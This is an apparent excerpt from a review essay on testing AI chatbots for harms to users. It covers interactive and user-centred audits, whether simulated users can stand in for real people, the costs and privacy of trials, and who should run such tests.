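In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticise most current tests for examining single replies, assuming all users are alike, and measuring what a model can do but not how it affects people. They recommend building tests around what users want and how they work with the model, tracing how the model's behaviour affects them, and choosing between live participants, chat logs and simulated users according to the question. Chat logs show real behaviour, but they are hard to obtain and rarely reveal causes. Studies with live participants can reveal causes but cost more.

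Their main concern is harm that builds up over many conversations, such as a student's growing dependence on an AI companion. They do not test the approach, but one of their suggestions could make testing much cheaper. Once an experiment has shown that a model's behaviour affects people, developers can check for it without recruiting anyone. For example, if a trial showed that patients choose better care when a chatbot asks how their headache began, a simple automatic test could check whether each new model asks that question.

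Chatbots that remember their users are harder to test, because two people can get different answers to the same question. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing at the Interaction Level*, Cha (2026) argues that outside audits miss harms that depend on a user's history, and that members of one group may disagree about what is harmful. Someone might welcome food suggestions from their own culture at first and later find them stereotyped. Cha proposes letting users report harm during a conversation and explain it if they wish. They could also adopt or reject other people's descriptions instead of explaining everything themselves.

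Cha argues against the alternative of having the chatbot learn what each user dislikes, because people whom the default suits badly would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. That seems right, but the same people would also do much of the reporting under Cha's proposal, which nobody has yet tried. The proposal also covers only harms that users recognise, so the tenant who never learned about the deposit rules would have nothing to report.

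In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried out their proposal. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's view that a resource matters for what it lets people do and be, which depends on their circumstances. For example, a chatbot's advice to see a doctor does little for someone who can't afford one. Twelve people each researched a question about sexual or reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression, using ChatGPT, Google Search and Layla's Got You, an older chatbot that gives fixed replies to keywords.

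The same feature helped some people and hindered others. Google's list of sources let people choose whom to trust, but one participant found it too much to take in. Another trusted ChatGPT without asking for sources because of its confident tone, while a more sceptical participant asked for statistics and wanted to check the links. An average satisfaction score would have hidden these differences.

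The study had three people per question, most of them highly educated, so it cannot show how common these reactions are. The researchers also relied on what participants did and said during the session, and did not follow up to see whether they made better decisions later. The method is better suited to finding out why a tool fails some people than to measuring how many. A city could try it with a dozen residents first, then design its larger trial around the problems they had.

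### Whether simulated users can replace people

Simulated users could make many of these tests faster, but they tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The table compares people's messages with those from one simulated user, GPT-4o.

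| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small follow-up, the researchers told one simulated user to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

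Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. In the shopping study, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The agent also served speakers of African American English worst, and a developer relying on simulation would have the least accurate picture of how it performed for them.

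Simulated users are also poor at imitating people who give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, a model wrote a possible next message from the customer, which Chen compared with the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made it more reluctant overall, but it still didn't lose interest in the same conversations as the real customers. A customer who doesn't want to buy is different from a claimant who can't cope with a form, but the result is still a good reason not to use simulated users to estimate how many people abandon a claim.

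Researchers have made some progress in simulating users. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people got help from AI with mathematics or writing. Giving simulated users detailed profiles of those people, including their knowledge and writing style, raised the correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as using people.

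In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models, then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each person. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models much as the people did, but they were poor at predicting individual choices. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for predicting what happens to one person.

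Other researchers are trying to make simulated users more varied. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that all 24 simulated users they tested differed substantially from real users. A combination of two that behaved differently was closer to real users than either was alone.

In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the same group had a model describe a real user, simulated a conversation from the description, and revised the description wherever the simulation went wrong. After ten rounds, the average score for similarity to the original user rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Another model gave the scores, though the researchers checked its judgements against people's. They did not test whether the improved simulated users predict how many real people get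 what they need. The method also starts from real conversations in English with at least four messages from the user, so it leaves out most people who gave up quickly.

Simulated users can still reveal problems. In *SIM-UT*, Munns and Meyer (2026) ran more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages with chatbots that advise patients how urgently they need care. Both a specialised medical model and general-purpose ones sometimes played down symptoms that could be life-threatening for a mother or child. A developer should fix such a failure without waiting for a trial with patients. A good result with simulated users is much weaker evidence than a failure, because real patients may leave out more information.

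### Cost, speed and privacy

Paying participants is fairly cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £10.40 per person. At that rate, paying the city's 770 participants would cost about £8,000. But their participants had already taken part in an online study. Finding people who are offline, visiting them and hiring interpreters could cost many times more than the payments.

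A bigger difficulty is that testing with people is slow. OpenAI had phased out the model tested in the Oxford trial by the time the trial was published. A developer could keep a panel of participants and a fixed set of tasks ready, so that testing a new model takes only weeks. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulated users and then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. Tests of identity checks and appeals stay useful for longer, because a new model doesn't change who can photograph a passport or who reads an objection.

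Reporting results by group means recording facts such as disability or income, and a leak could embarrass people or lead to them losing a job. Claimants may also fear that an agency will use their answers against them. An independent research team could collect this information with consent, keep it apart from claim files, and give the agency only group totals. It should also withhold totals for very small groups, since a town may have only one deafblind claimant. Collecting nothing protects privacy better, but then nobody can tell whether the system fails disabled people more often than others.

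### Who should run the tests

Developers are best placed to test whether people can ask for help and judge the answers, because one trial can inform every product that uses the model. The organisation that deploys a system should test the identity check, the web page and the alternatives for people who fail the check, because it controls them. A small council can't run a trial with 770 people, but it could ask its supplier for one and watch eight disabled residents use the finished service. A regulator or ombudsman is better placed to run test appeals, since an agency has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

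Existing rules and guidance call for parts of this testing. Britain's Service Standard tells central government teams to include disabled people in their user research. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices recommends testing with at least 15 people from each main group of users. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of finding a fault that stops one user in ten. Many general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FDA's device rules, even though people ask them health questions.

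Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The audit compares results by sex and ethnicity, but not by disability, and it doesn't count applicants who could not operate the test. A North Carolina bill filed in April 2026 would require health chatbots to have a licence and peer-reviewed evidence that they work. Zhong and colleagues, who discuss the bill, want regulators to also require tests with people of different identities, occupations and levels of trust in institutions.

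When testing is voluntary, an agency that publishes how many eligible people it turned away will look worse than one that never counted. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every agency to report the same figures and checking those figures by phoning some of the people who gave up.
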